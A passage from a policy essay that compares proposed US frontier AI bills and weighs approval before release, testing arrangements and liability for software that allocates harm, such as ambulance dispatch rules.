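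OpenAI once openly advocated licences for powerful models, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recalls, before the political mood turned against regulation. It has since turned again. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals before the US Congress in December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones:

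- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. It relies on independent organisations to do the testing.
- **The FRONTIER Act** also relies on independent testers and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government standards. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

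None of them is aimed at harm-allocation rules. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised, counts stolen models, loss of control and harm from catastrophic risks among "critical safety incidents", according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The newsletter Policy Gradients reported that this version generally left the deployment and use of AI to the states. The SAFE AI Act's liability for unintended actions would not help the villagers either, because software that makes them wait to minimise total deaths is working as its designers intended.

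The bills disagree over who should test. Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom, who supports the FRONTIER Act, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI and that competing independent verifiers will do better if they are accountable for real-world results. Without that accountability, a developer could look for the most lenient verifier, a problem that commercial ethics boards also have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent while only about five companies build the most advanced models. It also warns that an agency can enforce an approval requirement only as far as its staff and tools allow. An agency approving dispatch software would have many more products to test, though each test would be simpler.

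### The case against approval beforehand

Mark and Scher argue that if AI surpasses human intelligence, it may be too late to act after a disaster. This argument is much weaker for harm-allocation rules, because an ambulance service can correct a bad setting within a day of discovering it. Critics can therefore reasonably ask why anyone should wait for permission to use such a rule.

Opponents' best argument against prior approval is that people die during the delay. In the ambulance example, waiting a year for the company's setting leads to 15 deaths. To save lives on balance, a year-long review would have to prevent more than 15 later deaths, perhaps by correcting a fault that would have killed four people a year for four years. If the company would have found the fault itself within a few months, the review would do more harm than good. Provisional approval meets much of this objection,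 because using the compromise setting during the review would prevent 13 of the 15 deaths.

Approval can also protect established companies, as Stigler would have predicted. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments merely postponed the problem. The EU has tried to help small firms with simpler paperwork, but its exemption for older software favors established companies. A newcomer in 2028 must comply from the first day, while an established rival can keep selling an unchanged product without complying. The rival also has a reason not to improve a poor rule, because a significant change would end the exemption. A regulator could reduce these advantages by applying the same tests to old and new products and supplying the test calls free. Exempting small firms altogether would be harder to justify,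 because a bad dispatch rule is just as deadly when it comes from a small company.

Others would rely on liability. If developers had to pay for the harm they caused, they would have a reason to find faults that no official knows about, and nobody would have to wait for a permit. This could work well when software fails to recognise a cardiac arrest, because the recording and the outcome can show what went wrong. It works badly when the harm comes from the weights in a rule. In the ambulance example, where village deaths rise from 57 to 60, a bereaved family could show only a 3 in 60 chance that the new rule caused the death, and civil courts generally require proof that it probably did.

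Liability would also give some lives more weight than others. Damages for a death often depend partly on the income the family has lost. A company that programmed its software to minimise expected payments would therefore send the ambulance to the higher earner, unless a law forbade it.
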